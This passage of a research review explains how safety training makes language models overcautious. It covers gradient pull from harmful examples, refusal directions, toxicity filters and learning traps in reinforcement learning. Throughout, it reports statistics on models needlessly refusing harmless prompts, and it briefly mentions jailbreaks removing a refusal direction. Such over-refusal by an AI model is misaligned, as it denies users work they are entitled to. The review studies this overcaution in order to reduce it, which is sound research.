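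Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked how refusals spread to harmless prompts during training. They trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. None of the training examples showed a refusal of a harmless prompt. Yet as the models learned to refuse toxic prompts, they also refused more borderline harmless ones. The two larger models ended up refusing over 90% of toxic prompts, but their refusal rate on borderline harmless prompts rose above 20%. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing ordinary prompts, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms, reached about 10% partway through training.

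Lu and colleagues explain this with a standard approximation. If training teaches the model to refuse prompt x, the probability that it refuses another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to

K(x′, x)

where K measures how far the same parameter changes affect the model's outputs on both prompts. They estimated K for 25 prompts of each type, looking only at the first token of the response. Between toxic and borderline prompts it was high from the start, and it hardly changed during training. The models were learning to refuse without getting any better at telling the two types apart.

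Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, found a similar overlap in models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes at each layer. They trained probes, small classifiers that take hidden states as input, to tell 100 harmful prompts from 100 ordinary ones. The probes did this well, but they classified borderline prompts from OR-Bench much like harmful ones. However, the ordinary prompts were everyday instructions that the models didn't refuse. A probe could have separated them from the harmful prompts by detecting sensitive subjects, which borderline prompts also have by design.

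A probe that compares harmful prompts directly with borderline ones is a better test. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, ran this test on Llama-2-7B-Chat. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe's ability to separate the two types rose to 0.86 at layer 13, then fell to 0.68 by layer 29 of 32. So the model does compute much of the difference, but it is harder to detect in the layers closest to the response.

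### How harmful examples pull harmless prompts toward refusal

Chen and colleagues' main concern, in this October 2026 study, is why models refuse borderline prompts even after training that labels those prompts correctly. They define a *refusal margin* for each borderline prompt x:

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

The margin is positive if the refusal is more likely than the answer. The study then looks at how training on harmful prompts changes the margin.

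A *gradient* records how the training error would change if each parameter increased slightly, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let g_harm be the average gradient from harmful prompts paired with refusals. For the borderline prompt, let g_refuse be the gradient that would teach a refusal and g_answer the one that teaches the helpful answer. A small training step of size η on the harmful examples alone changes the margin by about

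η × (g_refuse · g_harm − g_answer · g_harm)

Each dot product is larger when its two gradients point in more similar directions. The margin therefore rises if learning to refuse harmful requests is more like learning to refuse this harmless request than like learning to answer it.

Suppose the dot products are 0.6 for refusing and 0.2 for answering, and η is 0.1. One step raises the log-probability of the refusal by 0.06 and that of the answer by 0.02, so the margin rises by 0.04. This change is tiny, but gradients from different harmful examples are similar, so their effects add up.

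The parameter space has one dimension for every adjustable number, but ten directions in it held 82% to 89% of the average harmful gradient, measured by squared length. This is partly because refusals resemble one another. When Chen and colleagues paired harmless prompts with the same refusals, the top ten directions accounted for 57% of the individual gradients' total squared length, compared with 78% for harmful prompts with refusals and 29% for harmless prompts with helpful answers. Repetitive refusals explain some of the concentration, which fits the finding about stock refusal statements, but the harmful prompts add to it.

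Chen and colleagues split the change in the margin into a part inside the ten directions and a remainder. If the part inside is positive and outweighs the remainder, a small enough step on harmful examples must raise the margin. This condition held for 70% to 84% of the borderline prompts they checked, across three models and five stages of training.

That is good evidence that the pull exists, but weaker evidence that it matters much. The formula's predictions correlated only weakly with the changes in the margin after an actual step (0.24 to 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The calculation also leaves out the correctly labeled borderline prompts, which push the other way. When the training set included 100 of those and 200 harmful prompts, the correct labels usually outweighed the pull. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average margin on new borderline prompts fell from 0.215 to −0.093.

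Halving the weight of the harmful examples is a more direct test, since it should weaken their pull. In the same model, it raised the share of hard OR-Bench prompts answered from 66.0% to 68.6%, left XSTest unchanged, and improved scores on two other tests by 2 to 4 points. But safety on a test of harmful requests fell from 96% to 86%, a larger change than any of the gains. The pull from harmful examples seems to be real but modest in this setting.

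### What GOAL does

The remedy in Chen and colleagues' study is called GOAL, short for Gradient Orthogonalization with contrAstive Learning. It works in three steps:

1. Compute the gradients for harmful examples and find their ten main directions.
2. During training, remove from each borderline example's gradient whatever lies along those ten directions. Leave the other gradients alone.
3. Add a term to the training objective that pushes the hidden states of harmful and borderline prompts apart.

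The second step is odd because it changes the gradient that teaches the helpful answer and leaves the effect of harmful examples in place. Chen and colleagues justify it by showing that, within those ten directions, an update meant to teach the answer can raise the probability of refusing more than the probability of answering. This happened for 70% to 76% of the borderline prompts they tested, so removing that part of the update should usually help.

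The table gives the percentage of borderline prompts that each model answered. "Plain training" means supervised training on the same 500 correctly labeled examples without GOAL's additions.

| Model | Test | Before | Plain training | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | XSTest | 69.8% | 80.9% | 92.0% |
| | OR-Bench, hard | 62.3% | 58.1% | 70.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | XSTest | 80.0% | 89.8% | 95.1% |
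| | OR-Bench, hard | 26.5% | 66.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | XSTest | 75.1% | 89.8% | 92.9% |
| | OR-Bench, hard | 20.0% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | XSTest | 96.0% | 96.9% | 98.7% |
| | OR-Bench, hard | 84.4% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

GOAL did this with little or no loss of safety. In a blind comparison of Llama-2-7B-Chat responses, people found needless refusals on 21.5% of prompts after plain training and 10% after GOAL. They also rated GOAL's answers more helpful and more accurate.

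Still, plain training with correct labels produced about three-quarters of the OR-Bench gain in both Llama models. GOAL had a negligible advantage over plain training on OR-Bench for the newer Qwen3-8B, which already refused few borderline prompts. Gemma is the most interesting case for the theory because it refused more of the hard OR-Bench prompts after plain training, even though every label was correct and some training examples came from that benchmark.

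The study used supervised training and didn't test whether the same ten-direction pattern appears in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues say that the pull from harmful examples may not be the only cause of over-refusal. All four models had already had safety training before the study, so the experiments can't show whether their original overcaution came from correct labels or wrong ones.

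### One refusal direction or several?

Caution would spread easily if all refusals used the same internal mechanism. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported something close to this, and the idea has shaped much of the later research. Their method takes the average hidden state for prompts that a model should refuse and subtracts the average for harmless prompts. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction r. Researchers can then alter a hidden state h while the model is running:

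- To induce refusals, replace h with h + αr, where α sets the strength.
- To suppress them, replace h with h − (h · r)r, which removes the part of h that lies along r.

Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later work by two groups. One found whole families of directions that can control refusal. The other separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusing. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal.

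*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals of crime and hate speech, questions too vague to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person, as well as needless refusals of XSTest prompts. The directions were clearly different, with a cosine similarity typically between 0.4 and 0.6 and close to 0 for some pairs, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

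But adding almost any of these directions had the same effect. With any one of them added, Gemma 2 refused at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. The refusals differed in style, with some directions producing moral objections and others producing confusion or reminders that the model isn't human. Joad and colleagues traced this pattern to a shared core of internal features, plus others specific to each kind of refusal. At such high strengths the model refuses nearly everything, so these figures alone can't show whether one direction is more selective than another. But the researchers also tried weaker settings and found broadly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

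A shared core would explain how training on one kind of refusal could increase other kinds. The evidence for this is indirect, because Joad and colleagues altered the models' hidden states by hand instead of training the models. The core also may not extend to every language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the refusal direction for Belarusian closely matched the English one, while those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba differed substantially from it. Adding the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on refusals in English. Overcaution learned from English examples might therefore spread to some languages much less than to others.

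### How a penalty can hurt similar good responses

Training can also lower the probability of a good response by penalizing a bad one that resembles it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They studied DPO, which trains a model to widen the gap in probability between a preferred and a rejected response. The gap can widen even if both responses become less likely.

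In one experiment, they trained models on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while "Yes" became more likely. A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose each word's score is a hidden number multiplied by a fixed weight, and the weights are +2 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". To raise "No" relative to "Never", training increases the hidden number. An increase of 1 changes the scores as follows:

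- "Yes": +2
- "No": −1
- "Never": −2

The gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 1, as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. If each word started with a probability of one-third, "Yes" would end up at 94% and "No" at 5%.

Razin and colleagues show that displacement is worse when the model's hidden states for the two responses are more similar. Their safety example shows the opposite of overcaution. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the most similar pairs from the training data prevented the fall.

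The effect also occurs in reinforcement learning. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied one GRPO update to small models for a single mathematics question, measured how the probability of the correct responses changed, and reset the model before the next question. Many correct responses gained very little probability, and some became less likely. Most of them gained far more when the researchers trained only on the positive advantages.

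The smallest gains came on questions where the penalized responses were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. If the developer cares only about the answer, penalizing a right answer for its format is a mistake, and here it limited the gains for other correct answers that the verifier had accepted. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a similar result for models that use search tools. It adds that a penalized response has more influence if the model assigned it a low probability.

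Penalties are still useful. When Deng and colleagues dropped all of them for a full training run, the average score fell by 1.3% compared with ordinary GRPO. The experiments compare responses to the same question, so they don't show that a penalty on one subject makes good answers on another less likely. But they do imply that if an oversensitive harm classifier flags one good answer about poisons in a detective novel, the model may also become less likely to give similar answers that the classifier would have passed.

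### What toxicity filters did to language models in 2021

A model can get worse at predicting harmless text when the penalized feature is the way a group of people writes or the words used to describe them. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four methods of reducing toxic output to GPT-2 and measured the damage by *perplexity*, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes, raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

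Stronger detoxification made the disparity worse. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. At the strongest setting of one detoxification method, it was almost 400 times as high. People also rated the detoxified models' continuations of short prompts lower when the prompts were in African American English. Xu and colleagues blame biased labels and samples in the data used to train the toxicity classifiers.

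Three of the four methods act only while the model is writing, so most of this damage wasn't learned. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), by Welbl and colleagues, is better evidence of what a model learns, because it also covers models trained from scratch on filtered text. The researchers used Perspective API, a toxicity scorer, to remove documents that scored above a cutoff, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. With the strictest cutoff, the model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text.

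Filtering made the models worse at predicting text about every group the researchers tested, especially marginalized groups. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but after filtering it did worse on text about the women. Among the ethnic groups, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened those predictions the most. Filtering also worsened predictions of tweets in African American English more than those in White-Aligned English.

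After strong detoxification, most of the text that the scorer still rated as very likely toxic was harmless according to human raters. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs with a toxicity score above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". A developer who relied on the score would have kept filtering, with less and less real toxicity left to remove.

In 2025, Mire and colleagues found dialect bias in reward models, and in 2026, Yang found smaller, mixed effects, also in reward models. Neither study trained a policy on the reward models' scores, so they don't show whether a modern chat model would lose as much as the models of 2021 did.

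### Does overcaution need wrong penalties?

Supervised training can make a model overcautious without penalizing any good answers. Lu and colleagues produced needless refusals by training on harmful prompts labeled "refuse" and ordinary prompts labeled "answer", and so did Xue and colleagues. The dispute is about how much of the overcaution in real systems arises this way and how much comes from scorers marking down good answers.

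Suppose a developer corrects every wrong label but keeps the same prompts, amount of data and training method. If wrong penalties are the main cause of needless refusals, the refusals should fall most of the way to their level before safety training. If the main cause is caution spreading from correctly labeled harmful examples, most of the refusals should remain, because those examples are still in the data.

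Correcting a label does two things, though. It stops pushing the model toward refusing a borderline prompt and starts pushing it toward answering. A large fall in refusals could therefore exaggerate the harm that the wrong labels had done. Another training run that leaves out the borderline prompts would separate the two effects. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Training data | Refuses new borderline prompts |
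|---|---|
| Before safety training | 2% |
| Harmful and ordinary prompts only | 18% |
| The same, plus borderline prompts labeled "refuse" | 30% |
| The same, plus borderline prompts labeled "answer" | 6% |

Here, caution spreading from correct labels adds 16 points and the wrong labels add 12. Correcting the labels removes 24 points, twice what the wrong labels had added. The studies by Xue and Lu provide real versions of the first two rows, and Chen and colleagues trained models on data like that in the last row. None of them trained a matching model with wrong labels, so we can't use their results to separate the effect of wrong labels from the spread from correct ones.

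The best evidence for reinforcement learning is Xue and colleagues' experiment, in which refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts rose from 16.8% to 98.5%. The paper describes the reward only as a rule that checks whether a response is harmful. If that rule also fully rewarded refusals of harmless prompts, some of the rewards were wrong, and the experiment isn't a clean test of whether caution spreads when the scores are correct. Refusals of school math stayed at zero, so the caution spread less widely than under supervised training.

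Both accounts can be true of the same training run. The OpenAI policy that refused every harmless prompt may be an example, because the raters may have made no mistakes even though the reward model trained on their ratings scored refusals too highly. If so, correcting the reward model's scores could have prevented the problem, but correcting the ratings would have changed nothing. Any test of the two accounts therefore has to specify whether it corrects the human ratings or the reward model's scores.

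## Why does avoidance not correct itself?

A learner that underrates an action stops taking it, so it gets no results that could expose the mistake. Overrating an action is easier to correct, because the learner keeps taking it until the bad results expose the mistake. Underrating also persists in language model training, because once a model has almost stopped giving a good answer, even a perfectly accurate scorer can rarely reward it.

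### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. A review chapter, *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), illustrates it with restaurants. People go back to the ones they like, so they soon find out if a good first meal was a fluke. After a bad meal they stay away, so they never find out if a good restaurant just had a bad night.

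Suppose a good action earns a reward 60% of the time, and a faulty scorer penalizes it the other 40%. A learner that quits at its first penalty has about a 92% chance of quitting within five tries, because the probability of five rewards in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If it had to continue for 100 tries, it would receive about 60 rewards and 40 penalties, and could tell that the action usually earns a reward.

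Few learners give up that quickly. A more patient one might drop an action only when that action's penalties outnumber its rewards by k. The chance that it ever drops the good action is then (0.4 / 0.6)^k. It always eventually drops a bad action that earns a reward only 40% of the time, after 5k tries on average.

| Quits when penalties lead by | Chance of ever dropping the good action | Average tries before dropping the bad action |
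|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 5 |
| 3 | 30% | 15 |
| 10 | 2% | 50 |

A patient learner is less likely to give up on the good action, but it also wastes more tries on the bad one. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off more generally: slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also makes learners persist with poor choices.

The bias can arise even if a learner doesn't quit an action after poor results but only tries it less often. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a learner that tries an action twice, then ten more times if the first two payoffs averaged above zero, but only once more if they didn't. The true average payoff is zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner's average of all the payoffs it has seen is −0.141 on average, and it is below zero 58.7% of the time.

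Suppose the learner's first two payoffs average +1. Ten more payoffs, which average about zero, lower the overall average to 2/12, or about 0.17, and so remove most of the error from early good luck. If the first two average −1 and the learner gets only one more payoff, also about zero, the overall average rises only to about −0.67, so most of the error from bad luck remains.

Denrell shows that the bias grows when payoffs vary more and disappears as samples accumulate. A learner that took more samples after a bad start would have the opposite bias. Even among learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, most underestimate the action, though their estimates are right on average because a minority overestimate it by more.

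### When people stop noticing what would correct them

Avoidance can also persist when the feedback contains no errors. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, had 101 people play beekeepers who had to decide whether to harvest honey from cartoon bees. The 16 types of bee differed in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular pair of features, such as spots and antennae. Harvesting from a friendly bee earned 2 cents, and harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10. Some participants always found out whether the bee was dangerous, while the others found out only if they tried to harvest.

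In a later test without feedback, people who had always received feedback earlier chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the others. The others were more likely to follow a rule based on one feature, such as avoiding every spotted bee. Someone who follows this rule never gets stung, so nothing seems wrong, but they miss a third of the friendly types. If they have stopped looking at antennae, the rule seems justified, because harvesting from spotted bees loses 4 cents on average.

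Rich and Gureckis found the same trap in a computer simulation of how people learn categories. The simulated learner escaped it when it received the same amount of feedback about randomly chosen bees. The trap therefore came from which bees the feedback covered, since a learner that gets feedback only on the bees it approaches learns nothing about the ones it avoids. It was less clear whether the trap cost the human participants money, because the two groups' earnings didn't differ significantly.

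More experience doesn't seem to help much. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) defined a *learning trap* as a stable false belief that survives extensive experience, and found that people fell into this one despite several attempts to prevent it. According to *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), about 45% of participants settled on a one-feature rule and only about 20% learned the right one. In one of their own experiments, Budiono and colleagues gave 19 trapped people another 64 trials, and none learned the right rule. Of 25 trapped people who could also watch a partner using the right rule, about a third learned it. The same team's *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (2025), which covers five experiments, also found that watching a good example helped some people but most stayed trapped.

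Early experience can make the trap more likely. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) ran a similar game with about 75 people in each condition. With full feedback, 5.3% of people ended up with a one-feature rule, compared with 21.3% when they got feedback only on bees they approached. The share rose to 42.7% when the first dangerous bees arrived before one of the safe kinds, so that a single feature seemed to predict danger. An order designed to prevent the trap didn't work, and 28.9% still fell into it.

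Age may matter too. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task of this kind and learned its true structure better.

A model that refuses every request containing "kill" is much like someone who avoids every spotted bee. It would have to answer some programming questions before it could learn from reward that stopping a Python process is different from hurting a person. This is only an analogy, because people in these experiments form a belief over a few dozen choices, while training adjusts a model's probabilities over many thousands of responses.

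### One-sided feedback

Computer scientists study a simple version of this problem called *apple tasting*, after someone who sorts apples and can check one only by tasting it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) defines it as a game in which the learner labels each item 0 or 1 and sees the correct label only if it chose 1. The paper's example is a spam filter. Users can report spam that the filter lets through, but they usually can't report a real message that it hides because they never see it.

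This is *one-sided feedback*, which means the learner finds out whether an action was good only if it takes that action. Some algorithms can still learn under these conditions, partly by sometimes acting against their current best guess.

Training with GRPO doesn't fit the definition exactly, because refusals get scores too. But if a policy refuses a harmless request eight times and an accurate scorer gives every refusal a 0, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. In practice the feedback is one-sided, because at least one of the eight responses must be an answer for the policy to learn that answering is better.

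### How rarely a rare behavior gets a chance

Each update changes a policy's probabilities only slightly, so a policy is more like the patient learner in the table than one that stops after a single penalty. A common good behavior should survive random penalties, even at a rate of 40%, as long as its average reward is still higher than that of the alternatives. Systematic penalties are therefore a better explanation than the hot stove effect for why a policy drops a common behavior in the first place. The hot stove effect matters more once the behavior is rare, because the behavior can then stay rare even after someone fixes the scorer.

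Suppose a policy now shows the behavior with probability 0.001. The chance that it appears at least once in a group of eight responses is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁸ ≈ 0.8%

That is about one group in 125. The other groups contain no evidence about the behavior. Groups of 16 would raise the figure to 1.6%, but the same number of responses would make half as many groups.

Groups that lack the behavior can still make it rarer. If some of the sampled responses are good and others are bad, training makes the good ones more likely, and because probabilities must add up to 1, other responses lose some of theirs. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give a formula for how often a group of N responses leads to an update but doesn't include a particular rare good response:

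(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

Here τ is the probability of the rare response and μ is the probability of any good response. The first term is the chance that the rare response doesn't appear. The other two remove the cases where all the responses are good or all are bad, because those groups cause no update. With μ at 0.5 and τ at 0.001, the results are:

| Group size | Chance of an update without the rare response |
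|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 98% |
| 64 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

The risk is highest at intermediate group sizes, because very small groups often cause no update and very large ones often include the rare response. Developers' computing budgets usually put them in this intermediate range. In a simulation with 10,000 correct actions among 128,000, Plyusov and colleagues found that training raised the total probability of the correct actions at every group size, but at intermediate sizes that probability became concentrated on a few of them. Language models showed a similar pattern on contest mathematics. Training with groups of eight instead of two improved accuracy on the first attempt but lowered the chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, probably because the model had lost some of its less common solutions.

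Other work on reinforcement learning describes the same limit. According to *MInTRL* (2026), when samples are limited, training treats good responses that were never sampled as if they had earned no reward. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that when correct solutions are unlikely, training can instead reinforce the response the model already favors, even if that response is wrong.

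### Can reinforcement learning bring a behavior back?

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The team built a text game in which a key usually opens a locked chest. The key sometimes fails by chance, but in a few games the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. For the rule they studied most closely, switching tools is the better choice after the key has failed twice. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million of these games, controlling how often the games showed a player switching in time. Then they trained the models further with GRPO, without a KL penalty.

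Nine of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch when the original games showed the switch in 1 in 23 such decisions, but none of 90 runs did when the games showed it in at most 1 in 232. In those 90 runs, training removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the models had given to switching. The key still worked most of the time, so training kept reinforcing its use.

The outcome was nearly always all or nothing. The game had nine rules to test, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of them, 53 learned it on all nine, and only 19 ended up in between. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the odds from a number they calculated before training:

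expected successful groups = number of groups × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

where q is the chance that a single attempt makes the switch and wins. (They calculated q separately for each problem, so this is a simplified version.) With about 10 expected successful groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did.

The number of attempts alone poorly predicted whether a run would succeed. Runs with groups of 4, 16 and 256 all used 102,400 attempts, but 9 of 10 succeeded with each of the two smaller sizes and only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. A second success in the same group adds little, so spreading successes over many groups is better. More training also helped. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none of the 90 runs had learned.

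If the same threshold applied to the behavior with probability 0.001, a run with groups of eight would need about 4,400 groups for an even chance of reviving it, assuming the scorer always rewards it. If only one prompt in 100 calls for the behavior, the run would need about 440,000 groups. These figures are only illustrative, because the largest model in the study had 85 million parameters and the threshold changed with the training settings.

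In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on larger models. They rewarded the models for producing one exact movie quote. In some runs, they trained the models to suppress the quote before rewarding it.

| Model | Produces the quote before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
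| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Any of the three, after suppression | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The last row is the closest to a behavior that training has punished. But Clay and colleagues suppressed the quote directly with supervised training, which may remove a behavior more thoroughly than a low reward does. In the game, the switch was rare because the original data rarely showed it. Neither experiment tested whether a good behavior returns after wrong penalties have driven it out and the scorer has been corrected, so how often it returns remains unknown.

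Clay and colleagues also found that partial credit can help. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved a contest mathematics problem 3.9% of the time before training. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%, while rewarding intermediate steps as well raised it to 92.2%. A version trained to suppress the correct answer learned to complete some of the steps but still never reached that answer.

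*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a model whose supervised training data included no high-risk patients. The model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no successful example to build on. When 30% of the high-risk examples were kept in the data, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its sampled attempts.

Theory also suggests that training depends heavily on the original model's chance of producing a correct response. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that the amount of training required stays manageable if that chance is reasonable. For a model that picks tokens uniformly at random, the chance shrinks exponentially as responses get longer.

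### What weakens the trap

The KL penalty can keep a behavior from disappearing. Suppose a policy starts out giving a certain good answer 20% of the time and refusing otherwise, and wrong penalties make the answer receive 0.4 less reward than a refusal on average. If β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1, the optimal policy still gives the answer about 0.5% of the time, which is low but common enough to sample. If β is 0.001, the answer effectively vanishes.

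The KL penalty also applies when every response in a group gets the same reward. Such groups can help training even though their advantages are all zero. On a small artificial task in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's final error rose from 6.3% to 29.7% when training skipped them.

This protection depends on the starting model. If that model rarely showed the behavior, the KL penalty helps keep it rare. In the key-and-hammer game, runs with a strong KL penalty needed about one and a half times as many successful groups.

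The pull of the KL penalty can also fade just when the policy needs it most. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, and the KL anchor, studied models that can either answer or abstain. If P is the probability of answering, the pull on its log-odds is

β × P(1 − P) × (distance from the starting log-odds)

If a model originally answered 88% of questions and its probability of answering, P, has fallen to 50%, the pull back toward its original behavior is about 0.5β. At 0.1%, the model is much further from where it started, but the pull is only about 0.009β. The push from the reward includes the same factor, P(1 − P), so it fades too. The model can still recover, but recovery can take an extremely long time.

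Che and colleagues tested this with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. This can happen even when every penalty is correct, because if the model gets most questions wrong, the penalties push it to abstain generally, even on questions it would have got right. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually started answering again, but that was a single run. The mathematical proof also relies on simplifications that an ordinary language model doesn't satisfy, so it isn't clear how common such collapses are in practice.

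Developers can make rare behaviors appear more often by raising the *temperature*, which makes sampling more random by dividing the log-odds between possible outputs. If a policy had just two possible responses, with odds of 1 to 999, a temperature of 1.5 would change the odds to about 1 to 100, and the rare response would appear in 7.7% of groups of eight responses instead of 0.8%. But real responses are sequences of many tokens, and a higher temperature adds mistakes throughout. Some developers instead reward the policy for staying random, but Che and colleagues show that this incentive also fades as a response becomes very rare.

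A policy can recover a behavior on one kind of prompt by learning from another. In one run of the key-and-hammer game, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the nine rules during training. Its probability of switching tools for that rule still rose by 93 percentage points, because switching had worked for other rules. If a model learns that harmless questions about "killing" a process deserve answers, it might become more willing to answer harmless questions about "shooting" a photograph. But caution can spread in the same way, so shared learning helps only if the behavior succeeds often enough on some prompts.

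The most reliable way to undo the avoidance may be to start again from a base model that hasn't been through the faulty training. If that model showed the behavior fairly often, an accurate scorer would have plenty of examples to reward. If the behavior was already rare, restarting can waste effort. In experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, spending a fixed budget on a single run worked better than splitting it among several fresh starts. At least one success occurred in 9 of 10 experiments with one start, 7 with two, 5 with four and 3 with eight.

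AI companies periodically train new base models, which should limit how long any one trap lasts. But a new model could inherit the gap if its developers reuse the faulty scorer, or if they fine-tune the new model on the overcautious model's responses, which would contain few examples of the missing behavior.

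## How can wrong penalties be found once the behavior has stopped?

To find a wrong penalty, a developer needs a good response and the low score it received. Once a policy has stopped giving that kind of response, its recent training log contains few or no such pairs, so the developer has to look elsewhere for evidence.

### Why the scorer looks accurate

Suppose a harm classifier flags every answer about poisons in detective novels and makes no other mistakes. A log contains responses to 10,000 harmless prompts, 200 of them on that subject. Early in training, the policy answers 150 of the 200 and refuses the rest, so the classifier makes 150 mistakes and is right about 98.5% of the responses. Later, the policy answers only one of the 200. An audit of the new log would put the classifier's accuracy at 99.99%, even though the classifier has not changed.

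Lenders have a similar problem, because they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that kept retraining its scoring model on the applicants it had accepted. The loans the model approved had a default rate of about 1.4% when it was tested on accepted applicants, but about 21% when it was tested on a representative set of new applicants. This lender's error was approving bad applicants, the opposite of a wrong penalty, but both kinds of error are hard to detect when the test data includes only cases that were already accepted.

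Filtered data also makes the next scorer harder to train. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat describes training a model to block fraudulent payments and then repeating the process a year later. The second model did much worse, even though the method and the amount of data were the same. Manapat says the main cause was that the first model had blocked many of the payments the second one needed to learn from.

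### Scoring answers the policy no longer gives

The most direct way to find wrong penalties is to score the kinds of responses the model no longer gives. A developer can get them from an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), another model, or people. Human reviewers mark which responses are good, and the developer runs those through the scorer and counts how many score low.

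An early checkpoint is usually the best source, because its responses are closest to the ones the scorer penalized. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. If an unchanged verifier rejects 10% of good responses at the start and 1% at the end, the policy's good responses must have shifted toward the kinds the verifier accepts. That shift may be harmless, as when some policies in the survey learned to put their final answers in the box that a popular mathematics checker looks for. Reading the good responses that the verifier rejected at the start shows whether the policy has given up anything valuable.

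Responses from other models are useful if the developer didn't save early outputs or if the policy rarely showed the behavior to begin with. But a scorer may treat another model's writing differently. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve about 4,400 problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. Most accepted more than 70% of correct solutions regardless of which model wrote them, and slightly more if the writer was strong. Their ability to catch wrong solutions depended much more on the writer. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

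Responses borrowed from another model may therefore give a fair estimate of how often a verifier rejects correct answers, but a very poor estimate of how often it accepts wrong ones. This finding comes from problems with definite answers and may not hold for penalties on style. If the other model never hedges, its responses can't reveal a penalty on hedging, so a person would have to write some hedged answers for the test.

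### Reviewing a random share of the rejections

When a filter blocks requests, the service can keep them, so reviewers can read a random sample. Suppose a filter has blocked 10,000 requests. Reviewers read 100 and find that 30 were harmless. The best estimate is that the filter wrongly blocked 30% of the total, or about 3,000 requests. The 95% range for the percentage is roughly

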